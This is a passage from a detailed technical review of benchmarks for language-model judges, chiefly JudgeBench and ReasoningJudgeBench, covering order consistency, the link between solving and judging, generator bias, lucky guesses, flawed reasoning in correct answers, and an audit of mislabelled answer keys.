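Tan and colleagues justify the strict rule by arguing that a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers is either guessing or unable to tell them apart reliably. Xu and colleagues likewise write that inconsistency shows a judge to be "randomly guessing, rather than substantively assessing". The strict rule also has a practical advantage because it gives no credit for luck. A developer who runs a judge once per pair gets the right verdict on an inconsistent pair only if the answers happen to come in the favorable order.

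*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, also treats a reversed verdict as a comparison the judge cannot resolve, and notes that averaging the two orders would hide this. However, it reports unresolved pairs separately instead of counting them as errors. This seems better, because a developer can detect an inconsistent verdict by swapping the answers, then discard the pair or pass it to a person, but gets no such warning when the judge is wrong in both orders. The strict rule scores both failures as zero, so a judge that reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs would get the same score as one that is wrong in both orders on those pairs.

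A judge can also be inconsistent without guessing at random. Lukassen and colleagues separate chance variation from the effect of order by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the order does. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, compared with more than 8% when the order changed, so most of Jev's reversals were effects of order. The same is probably true of most judges on JudgeBench, since Tan and colleagues set them, where they could, to write the most likely output every time.

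A judge can have some useful information about a pair and still reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped. Suppose it gives the correct answer a 70% probability when that answer comes first and 45% when it comes second. The strict rule counts this pair as a failure because the verdicts disagree, but a developer who averaged the two probabilities would get 57.5% and choose the correct answer. Averaging requires a judge that reports probabilities, and it helps only if the preference that remains after averaging tends to be correct.

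*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues against using consistency to measure a judge's quality when the judge's purpose is to rank many texts. Six models compared school texts by readability and student essays by quality, in both orders, and the resulting rankings were checked against human ratings. Reversals were concentrated in pairs that people had rated almost equally, where a mistake does little harm to the ranking. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders for 22% of the readability pairs and GPT-5.4-nano for 78%, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human one (0.68 and 0.69). Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted the quality of the ranking well, while overall consistency predicted it only weakly. With only 12 combinations, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

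This objection has less force for JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. Brocai and Becker themselves expect the effect to shrink where there is an objective standard and the candidates are well separated. When one answer in a pair is correct and the other is incorrect, they differ in the respect that matters, however similar they look, and a judge that cannot choose between them has missed that difference.

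Consistency is not a sufficient score on its own, because a judge can be consistently wrong. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of items but was right both times on only 61.0%, so it was wrong both times on about a fifth. Correcting a position bias also does not guarantee better judgments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined a related bias, in which a judge favors certain places in a list of possible scores. Balancing the order of the list reduced the bias but detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 cases, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias.

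Publishing both consistent accuracy and consistency settles much of the dispute, because readers can calculate the other measures from them when there are no ties or missing verdicts. *ParaPairAudioBench* reports both, along with accuracy for each position of the correct recording, which shows the direction of the bias. The judges in that benchmark rank the same whichever measure is used, but in the table above, GPT-4.1 is ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on consistent accuracy and behind it on single-order accuracy.

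### Accuracy under several conditions

Li and colleagues extend this kind of reporting to eight conditions. Four are types of error in the worse answer: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Three concern presentation (style, length and order), and the last is whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict. Each of the benchmark's 2,092 questions has one planted error, so researchers can trace a drop in accuracy to a type of error.

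The profiles show differences that are not visible in an overall score. On a subset of 139 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but detected a missing qualification in only 36.7% of the relevant cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy, 51.1%, but detected it in 51.7%. The detection figures are uncertain because only 30 pairs tested this condition. However, the strongest judge was also weak on omissions in a larger set.

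For the presentation conditions, Li and colleagues require a correct verdict both before and after the change, so their "Position Robustness" is the same quantity as consistent accuracy. On JudgeBench it ranges from 35.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 86.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The name is somewhat misleading, because a judge that guessed but picked the same answer in both orders would be perfectly robust to position and still score only 50%. Judges rank similarly on this measure across six benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.87, but this may reflect general ability as much as resistance to order effects.

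The mixture of scoring rules also affects Li and colleagues' comparison of JudgeBench with JudgeBench-Pro, the version with added biasing text. Position Robustness fell by 30.7 points on average, more than accuracy on the knowledge questions (28.4) or the reasoning questions (25.1). But Position Robustness uses the strict rule, while the two accuracy scores are averaged over both orders. A pair that goes from two correct verdicts to one loses a full point under the strict rule and half a point under the average. The larger drop therefore does not show that the biasing text affects sensitivity to order most.

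## Why questions that a model sometimes fails make hard pairs

Tan and colleagues chose mixed-outcome questions for JudgeBench because of what they call their key insight: a model that struggles to answer a question correctly every time will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They therefore expect the pairs to be hard for judges. The argument has three steps:

1. If the generator answers a question correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, the question is hard for it.
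2. A model that cannot reliably solve a question cannot reliably tell a correct answer to it from an incorrect one.
3. Pairs that are hard for the generator to judge are also hard for other judges.

### Are mixed-outcome questions hard?

A mixed outcome is only a rough sign of difficulty, because a model sometimes fails a question it normally gets right. With five attempts, a question that GPT-4o gets right half the time has a 94% chance of a mixed outcome, about four times the chance for a question it gets right 95% of the time. With the 20 attempts used for ReasoningJudgeBench, the ratio falls to about 1.6, so the rule selects less strongly for hard questions.

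The rule also discards the questions that GPT-4o got wrong every time, which are probably the hardest. The remaining questions are moderately difficult for GPT-4o.

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the 350 questions in JudgeBench, and it got 54.57% right. If most of the questions had entered the benchmark because of a rare mistake, GPT-4o would have solved nearly all of them. So the questions were hard for GPT-4o on average, although they could be a mixture of easy and very hard ones, and some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

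Selecting questions by outcome may produce hard pairs even from an easy dataset. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), eight judges decided whether both, one or neither of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems and 61% on competition problems, and the paper concludes that difficult problems are difficult to judge. But when exactly one answer was correct, as in every JudgeBench pair, five of the eight judges did better on the competition problems, probably because a grade-school problem on which two models disagree is unusually tricky for its kind.

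### Is judging easier than solving?

Judging ought to be easier than solving, since the judge is shown a correct answer and can guess between two options. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs. The figures are percentages, and the judging scores are consistent accuracy.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
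|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

(The published table gives Llama's solving score as 63.27% in mathematics and 67.86% in reasoning. With 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions, only the reverse is arithmetically possible.)

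The two abilities look closely related. The four models rank in the same order on both, and for three of them the scores differ by no more than two points. Tan and colleagues take this as support for their argument, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge can score up to 50% by guessing, while guessing rarely solves a ten-option question or a programming problem, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The judges also had instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two they were given. A judge that does this is solving the question, so its score should resemble a solver's. GPT-4o scored almost six points lower as a judge when it was instructed only to choose.

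All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, perhaps partly because checking a result can take much less work than finding it. In the number-base problem described earlier, a judge that could not have found the missing case, b = 49, can still confirm it. In base 49, the numerals 17 and 97 stand for 56 and 448, and 448 is 8 × 56.

In coding, by contrast, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly. There are only 42 coding pairs, but Gemini solved 27 of the problems and judged 11 pairs correctly, about what random guessing would give. Sensitivity to answer order, which cannot affect a solver, may explain some of this shortfall. It cannot explain all of it, because order cannot affect reward models either, and four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs.

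A more likely explanation is that a judge must work out what somebody else's program does, while a solver can choose a method it understands. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two kinds of coding pair, comparing GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing any reasoning. On RewardBench's pairs with a small inserted bug, both models were right at least 99% of the time. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, which require tracing the program's behavior, Jev was 21.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

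The second step of the argument is also logically too strong. Suppose a model solves a question in 70% of attempts and makes the same mistake in the rest. If it tries five times and takes the majority answer, it will be right 84% of the time. A judge that reasons at length can do something similar before it gives a verdict, so a model that is unreliable in a single attempt need not be an unreliable judge. But if the model is right in fewer than half of its attempts, repeating them makes the majority answer more likely to be the mistake.

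### Giving the judge the correct answer

A stricter test compares a judge's verdicts on questions it can solve with its verdicts on questions it cannot. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them from scratch, along with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each question. The other 40 came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench. The GPT-4 reference solutions for 15 of these 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers had to correct them.

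Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers. The finance professionals graded the answers to their own questions. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the six models then judged the pairs with no reference answer, with a reference answer they had written themselves, or with the human solution.

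The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. "Solved" and "failed" refer to whether the judge itself had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
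| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had failed to solve. That inability may be the cause, but the answers to those questions may also be harder to read or compare. The second explanation is less plausible because GPT-4o's agreement on failed questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it had a correct human solution to refer to. It could therefore mostly follow the answers and lacked only the right result.

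The true effect may be larger, because the researchers classed each question as solved or failed based on one attempt. A lucky success or a chance error puts a question in the wrong group and makes the two groups look more alike. However, each pair contains answers from two different models, and those answers often differ widely in quality. Krumdick and colleagues note that this makes the comparison fairly easy, so the kappa values are weak evidence of how the same judges would do on same-model pairs.

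When judges could not solve a question, writing their own reference answer lowered agreement for four of the five and made no difference to Phi 4. Zheng and colleagues saw a large improvement from the same technique, but on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve. The prompt that Tan and colleagues used may therefore help the judge on some JudgeBench pairs and mislead it on others.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used JudgeBench to test 14 models that, like Jev, give probabilities without written reasoning. On their own, the models scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. GPT-5.6 then wrote a short reference answer to each question, so the models only had to decide whether each answer's final result agreed with the reference. With these references, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the best reasoning models. Most of JudgeBench's difficulty for these judges was therefore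 in finding the correct result.

### Does JudgeBench measure judging or solving?

These results suggest that JudgeBench mainly measures whether a judge can solve the questions. Taking both answers from the same model probably strengthens this tendency, because it removes other clues about which answer is correct. In the mathematics study by Stephan and colleagues, the two answers usually came from different models, and judges tended to favor the stronger model even when its answer was wrong. When the weaker model had the correct answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. A judge that cannot solve the question seems to choose the answer that sounds more competent. Two answers from the same model sound about equally competent, so the judge has little besides the solution to base its choice on.

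Stephan and colleagues also found that solving scores accounted for 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. This is weaker support than it seems because they analysed each judge separately, which left only three values for the judge's own solving score, one for each dataset. Most of the variation must have come from the models whose answers were judged.

A model can also solve a question and still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* (2025) calls the share of questions where this happens the "solve-to-judge gap". When given the true answers, all the judges in that study performed at a similar level, as expected if their ability to solve the questions had been limiting them. Without the true answers, though, they often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. Krumdick and colleagues' results show the same gap. Even on questions GPT-4o had solved, its agreement with the experts was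 0.78 without a reference answer and 0.92 with one.

Whether this is a fault in the benchmark depends on what the developer needs. A developer who wants a judge to pick correct answers where no key exists needs a model that can both solve the question and apply the solution, and JudgeBench tests the two together. It is less useful for measuring whether a model reads arguments critically, because a wrong verdict could come from a failure to solve or a failure to check. Testers could separate the two by having each judge solve the questions as well, then reporting its judging accuracy on those it solved.

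If the hard part of judging is solving the problem, judging may not be the best use of a capable model. Stephan and colleagues found that using a judge to pick between two models' answers did not reliably improve results in mathematics. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote among the three answers worked better. Voting requires answers with short final results that a program can compare.

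### Hard for GPT-4o or hard for every judge?

The third step of the argument is that pairs that are hard for the generator are also hard for other judges. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may be especially hard for the model that wrote them, but they say this bias affects only that model and the comparison among the others is still fair. To measure the bias, they used the second set of 270 pairs, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers.

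| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude leads by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 on its own, a swing of almost 17 points. The selection rule explains this better than question mix or self-preference does. It picks questions on which Claude is unreliable, and Claude may also accept its own mistakes on those questions when it acts as a judge. The Claude set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but adjusting for this explains only about half a point of Claude's fall. Self-preference cannot explain the fall because both answers in each pair are Claude's.

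GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, although it should have had an advantage on Claude's. Tan and colleagues infer that Claude, as the stronger model, writes pairs that are harder for judges in general. Their other judges showed similar gaps between the two sets. The third step therefore holds in part. The pairs are hard for other models of the time but hardest for the generator, so a ranking that includes the generator is unfair to it.

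The claim that the test is fair to all other models is less certain. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined an older way of making tests harder, in which researchers use one model, the adversary, to filter out easy examples. Across 18 pretrained models, the filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same base as the adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially when the adversary was strong. The filtering also tended to keep examples whose labels human annotators disagreed on, so some of the added difficulty may have been noise.

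JudgeBench uses a milder filter than this. It selects questions that the generator sometimes gets right, and it never checks whether the generator judges the pair correctly. The filter could still put models related to the generator at a disadvantage, which in JudgeBench's case would be other OpenAI models. One of them, o3-mini, is still at the top of the ranking with 80.86%, but a handicap of a few points would be undetectable without a second set of pairs. Reporting scores on both the GPT-4o and the Claude pairs is a simple way to check.

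Li and colleagues report later results on both sets. Jev, a judge that does not reason in writing, scored 81.3% on 270 of GPT-4o's pairs and 70.9% on 170 of Claude's, so the Claude pairs are still harder for this kind of judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0% and 94.7% on the same pairs, so the Claude pairs are no longer harder for a judge this strong.

The same researchers show that stronger judges gain their advantage on items of middling difficulty. They rated each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On items from three benchmarks, Jev and GPT-6 both scored above 99% when all 13 judges were right and 9.6% when at least ten were wrong. But on JudgeBench pairs that six to nine of the judges got wrong, Jev scored 42.2 points lower than GPT-6. A pair is therefore most informative when it is moderately difficult for the judges being tested. Questions that the model writing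 the answers sometimes fails are moderately difficult for that model, so the benchmark works best for judges about as capable as it is.

### How the difficulty faded

Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers. These scores all use the 350 GPT-4o pairs:

| Judge | Score | How measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.57% | Consistent accuracy | Tan and colleagues |
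| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.29% | Consistent accuracy | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.86% | Consistent accuracy | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | One random order per pair | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | One random order per pair | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Averaged over both orders | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Averaged over both orders | Subramanian |

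The measures differ, and consistent accuracy is the strictest, so the table somewhat exaggerates the rise. The exaggeration is small for GPT-6 Astra, whose verdict changed on only three of the 350 pairs (0.9%) when Li and colleagues reversed the order. Even if it was wrong in the second order on all three, its consistent accuracy would be 92.3%, compared with 56.57% for GPT-4o.

Cao and colleagues list a similar score, 93.5%, for Kimi-K3, but it is not directly comparable. It comes from 154 test pairs drawn from a pool of 617, which must include most of the Claude-written pairs as well as GPT-4o's, and the judge gave its overall verdict with each pair's responses in only one order. They also screened the collection with another model, Qwen3.5-27B, which could have made the test easier, but this probably matters little because 617 of JudgeBench's 620 pairs remained. With 154 pairs, the margin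 of error is about four points either way, so Kimi-K3 belongs in the same range as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but the three cannot be ranked from these figures.

Much of the improvement comes from letting the judge reason before it answers, as one would expect if solving the question is the bottleneck. When Tan and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its score rose from 70.57% to 76.57% to 80.86%. Subramanian found that reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 84.4% to 93.1%. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, although he tested its reasoning version in only one order. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the questions, but memorised answers would not explain why the same model does so much better when it reasons first.

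Reasoning helps less when the judge lacks a fact. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points to its score on the reasoning pairs but fewer than five on the knowledge pairs. At high effort, it judged every coding pair correctly but only 67.53% of the knowledge pairs.

JudgeBench is no longer much use for ranking the strongest judges, since their scores differ by only a few pairs and some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. It still separates cheaper judges. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 70.1% in Subramanian's test, and the scores of models of Jev's kind spanned 18 points. Like JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench takes most of its answers from GPT-4o, so it will probably become less useful for ranking the strongest judges too.

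The remedy is to repeat the procedure with a stronger generator, which is possible for any dataset with an answer key. The new pairs would put that generator at a disadvantage, just as Claude's pairs did to Claude. They would also take more work to collect, because a better model gives mixed outcomes on fewer questions, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the knowledge questions.

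## What the correct label means, and how often it is wrong

The word "correct" in an outcome label could be taken to mean any of three things:

- The final result matches the key.
- The key is right.
- The reasoning that leads to the result is sound.

The grading program checks only whether an answer matches the answer key. Tan and colleagues say JudgeBench's labels reflect "objective correctness", but that also requires the key to be right.

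In one JudgeBench pair, both answers are wrong, but one is labeled correct because it matches the answer key. A hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 m, the prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and the question asks for the length of its path. Both answers set up the right integral, but instead of solving it, one states that numerical methods give 198.7 m and the other states 202.7 m. The key is 198.7 m, but Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the true length is 209.1 m. They trace the error to the conversion of a textbook problem into a ten-option question for MMLU-Pro, where 209.1 m became one of the wrong options.

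A judge can, without calculus, reject the answer labeled correct. The prey falls 180 m and lands 90 m away horizontally, so a straight line from the hawk to the landing point measures √(180² + 90²) ≈ 201.2 m, and the prey's curved path must be longer. A judge that notices this and picks 202.7 m as the less bad answer is marked wrong on the pair.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the key is wrong. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, has a question about two neighbors who each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, as if one of them ate only one apple a day. Conversely, bad reasoning can produce an answer that matches a correct key. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

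### Correct answers that are lucky guesses

The simplest way to be right without sound reasoning is to guess. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a question with probability p and otherwise picks at random among k options. It is then right through knowledge with probability p and right through luck with probability (1 − p)/k. The share of its correct answers that it owes to luck is

((1 − p)/k) / (p + (1 − p)/k)

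If p is 0.2, this comes to 0.4/0.6 = 67% for yes/no questions and 0.08/0.28 = 29% for questions with ten options. For a three-digit answer, with 1,000 possibilities, it is under 1%.

More than half of ReasoningJudgeBench, 791 of its 1,483 pairs, comes from five sources with short lists of options. The table applies the formula to these sources and, for comparison, to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It uses the same p for every source to isolate the effect of the number of options, although the model's real knowledge differs between sources.

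| Source | Kind of question | Pairs | Possible answers | Lucky share if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Everyday facts combined in several steps | 54 | 2 | 67% |
| FOLIO | Formal logic in plain English | 88 | 3 | 57% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 60 | usually 4 | 50% |
| ReClor | Logical reading from admission tests | 289 | 4 | 50% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 300 | up to 10 | 29% |
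| AIME | Competition mathematics | 38 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Keeping only questions with both correct and incorrect samples increases the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses. If a model reliably answers a question correctly, all its samples are correct and the filter removes the question. If it guesses on a yes/no question, 20 samples almost always include both answers, so the question stays. Suppose a model reliably answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and guesses on the other 20. Before filtering, about 90 answers in each round of sampling are correct, and ten of those (11%) are lucky guesses. After filtering, only the 20 guessed questions remain, so every correct answer is a lucky guess.

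That example assumes that the model either always knows the answer to a question or never does. At the other extreme, if the model had the same 20% chance of working out the answer on every attempt at every question, filtering would leave the lucky share at 67%. Real yes/no datasets probably fall between these two cases, so filtering will tend to raise the share. The effect is much smaller for three-digit answers, because 20 random guesses have only a 2% chance of including the right one, so filtering removes most guessed questions for having no correct answer.

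One JudgeBench pair responds to a question about which of four qualities is not a criterion for picking opinion leaders in publicity campaigns. Both answers find all four qualities important and then guess, and one guess matches the key. Land and Bikel note that the question depends on a list in a particular textbook, so reasoning cannot settle it.

The formula is only a rough guide, since models rarely guess evenly. A model that can rule out half the options will guess correctly more often than the formula predicts, while one drawn to a common misconception will do so less often. Even so, developers who train models on outcome rewards treat guessing as a serious problem. *UloRL* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice and true/false questions as short-answer questions to prevent it. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that the developers of Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and Kimi k1.5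 converted or discarded such questions, but argues that the questions are useful for training if the wrong options are well designed.

A response that reaches the right answer by luck still matches the answer key, so a judge that knows the right answer can be scored as correct for picking it. But a judge that carefully reads the reasoning in both responses may find nothing that favors the correct one. Xu and colleagues instruct judges to pick the answer that reaches the correct result with "the most sound and logical reasoning". When the correct response is a lucky guess, the other response may have better reasoning, and the judge then has to choose between the two criteria.

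Even when an answer is hard to guess, getting it right does not guarantee sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues asked a small model trained on outcome rewards to give final answers without any working, and collected its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. Across four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation. The researchers suspect that the model had partly memorised the answers during training. The formula accounts only for blind guesses, so it misses these cases.

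### How often correct answers have flawed reasoning

The most direct evidence comes from people who read solutions step by step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first wrong step, if there was one. At least three experts had to agree on each solution. These are the shares of solutions with a correct final answer in which they found an error:

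| Source of the problems | Level | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

OlympiadBench provides 184 of the 260 mathematics pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench. If the same rate held there, about 60 of those pairs would have a flawed solution labeled as correct. The true number could be quite different, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini were not among the twelve models. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error, which is a strict standard for a problem that asks only for a number. They disagreed on about 30% of the solutions, which the researchers discarded.

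Newer models still make such errors, but fewer of them. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had sometimes answered correctly, but never with a sound solution. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than the models' usual rates, because the problems were chosen as ones prone to unsound solutions.

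Outside mathematics, the estimates depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and reported flawed reasoning in 51.4% of their correct answers on ARC. It counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a numerical scale. By this measure, 55.4% of the correct answers on GSM8K also have flawed reasoning, compared with 3.5% in *ProcessBench*. Weaker models may explain some of the gap, but *ProcessBench* found no model with a notably higher rate than the others, so the definition probably matters more.

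*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied reasoning about written passages, including passages from ReClor. Pairs of annotators checked every step of 437 chains of reasoning from ten models against the passage. Of the chains with at least one step that the passage did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer and so would pass an outcome check. This is a share of the flawed chains, not of the correct answers. The researchers picked chains on which three judge models disagreed, so the figure describes difficult cases. They left out 65% of the ReClor questions because these ask about hypothetical facts that the passage does not contain.

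M-JudgeBench, an image-question benchmark by Chen and colleagues, directly tests how well judges assess reasoning. In some pairs, both answers are correct, but one has a flaw inserted in its reasoning. The table compares judges' accuracy on two kinds of inserted flaw with their accuracy on ordinary pairs, in which the same model wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, both with short reasoning.

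| Judge | Inserted logical error | Inserted minor slip | Ordinary same-model pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 92.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.4% | 41.3% | 46.0% |

The strong judges found the inserted flaws much easier to spot. The questions used for those pairs were easy, and the judge could compare the flawed answer with a clean one. These results therefore don't show that GPT-4o notices 97% of the logical errors that models make on their own.

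M-JudgeBench also includes pairs in which the outcome label conflicts with the visible reasoning, because one response is a bare correct result and the other is a full but incorrect argument. GPT-4o picked the bare result only 4.4% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. Picking the argument is a failure if the judge's task is to find the correct result. But none of the sampled models had solved these questions, and a judge that cannot solve a question has some reason to trust an argument over an unexplained result.

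Labelling the reasoning itself would avoid such conflicts, but it takes a lot of expert time. *ProcessBench* needed three to five experts to label each solution, whereas a program can check final answers against an answer key.

### An audit of benchmark labels

An outcome label also depends on the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Land and Bikel searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, RewardBench and RM-Bench. They had 114 models from 2023 to 2026 answer 20,986 items, then looked for items where the stronger models' answers tended to differ from the label.

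Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test taker is and how each question behaves. Here the test takers are models, and an answer counts as right if it agrees with the benchmark's label. The probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets the ability at which the curve turns, and a sets how sharply it turns. Very weak models agree with the label at rate c and very strong ones at rate d.

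Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flag the item if the curve with d = 0 fits better. Weak models guess both on hard pairs with correct labels and on pairs with wrong labels. Strong models agree with the label when it is correct and increasingly choose the other answer when it is wrong. The test can therefore distinguish hard items from mislabeled ones, which a count of failing models could not do.

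The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those in the analysis. To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label and decide whether the label was right, wrong or a matter of taste. It judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside matters of taste, 95% were mislabelled.

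For JudgeBench, the audit started with 249 of the 350 pairs and dropped eight before fitting the curves. The results for the remaining 241 are:

| Part of JudgeBench | Pairs analysed | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Mathematics | 41 | 3 | 7% |
| Coding | 37 | 1 | 3% |

The knowledge pairs stand out, but the counts for the other three parts are too small to rank them. The method flagged 21 pairs in all, or 8.7% of those it checked. A judge that rejected all 21 labels could score at most 91% on the checked pairs. The best judge in Subramanian's test scored 94.7% on all 350 pairs, or fewer than 19 errors, so it must have agreed with the label on some of the flagged pairs.

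A flagged pair does not always have its label reversed. In three of the eight JudgeBench pairs that Land and Bikel describe in detail, both answers reach the right result, so there is no incorrect answer to identify. In the hawk pair, both answers are wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Land and Bikel identify three main causes of wrong labels. The most common is a labelling rule that measures something other than answer quality. In one JudgeBench mathematics pair, both answers correctly find a sum of 14, which is option E. One omits the letter, and the other writes it eight times instead of five, so the label reflects only how the grader handled the format. The second check that Tan and colleagues added to catch format errors evidently missed some. In the flagged coding pair, the rejected program uses an efficient method but needs a library that the testing environment lacks. The program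 labelled correct runs there, but Land and Bikel expect it to be too slow for the largest inputs the problem allows.

This cause also affects RM-Bench. The audit flagged 32% of the items in the benchmark's hardest chat section, the highest rate of any section. These items pair a correct answer, cut down to its key information, with a detailed incorrect one. Sometimes the cutting removes too much. In response to a request for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the supposedly better answer restates the request in one sentence, while the supposedly worse one contains working code. Low scores on such pairs therefore don't always show that a judge or reward model prefers style to substance.

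Other errors come from the source dataset, as in the hawk question. MMLU-Pro used a language model to expand many questions from four options to ten, which sometimes added a second defensible answer. One question asks how a virus most commonly kills a cell. The answer marked correct is that the virus triggers the cell's own death program. An added option is that the cell explodes as the virus multiplies, another mechanism that textbooks commonly cite. JudgeBench kept the original answer key, so a judge that picks the added option is marked wrong on that pair.

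Some questions have no single best answer. One JudgeBench question is to find the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of −80. One answer is that the mean is undefined, which is the usual convention for real numbers, and the other is the complex number 4i√5. The answer key lists the complex number as correct, but the question does not specify which convention to use.

*ProcessBench* partly checks OlympiadBench's answer keys. Its experts occasionally found no error in a solution whose result did not match the key, which suggests that the key might be wrong. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases across the four datasets, mostly in the two at Olympiad level. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the experts could see the reference solutions and may have deferred to a wrong one.

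### What the audit can miss

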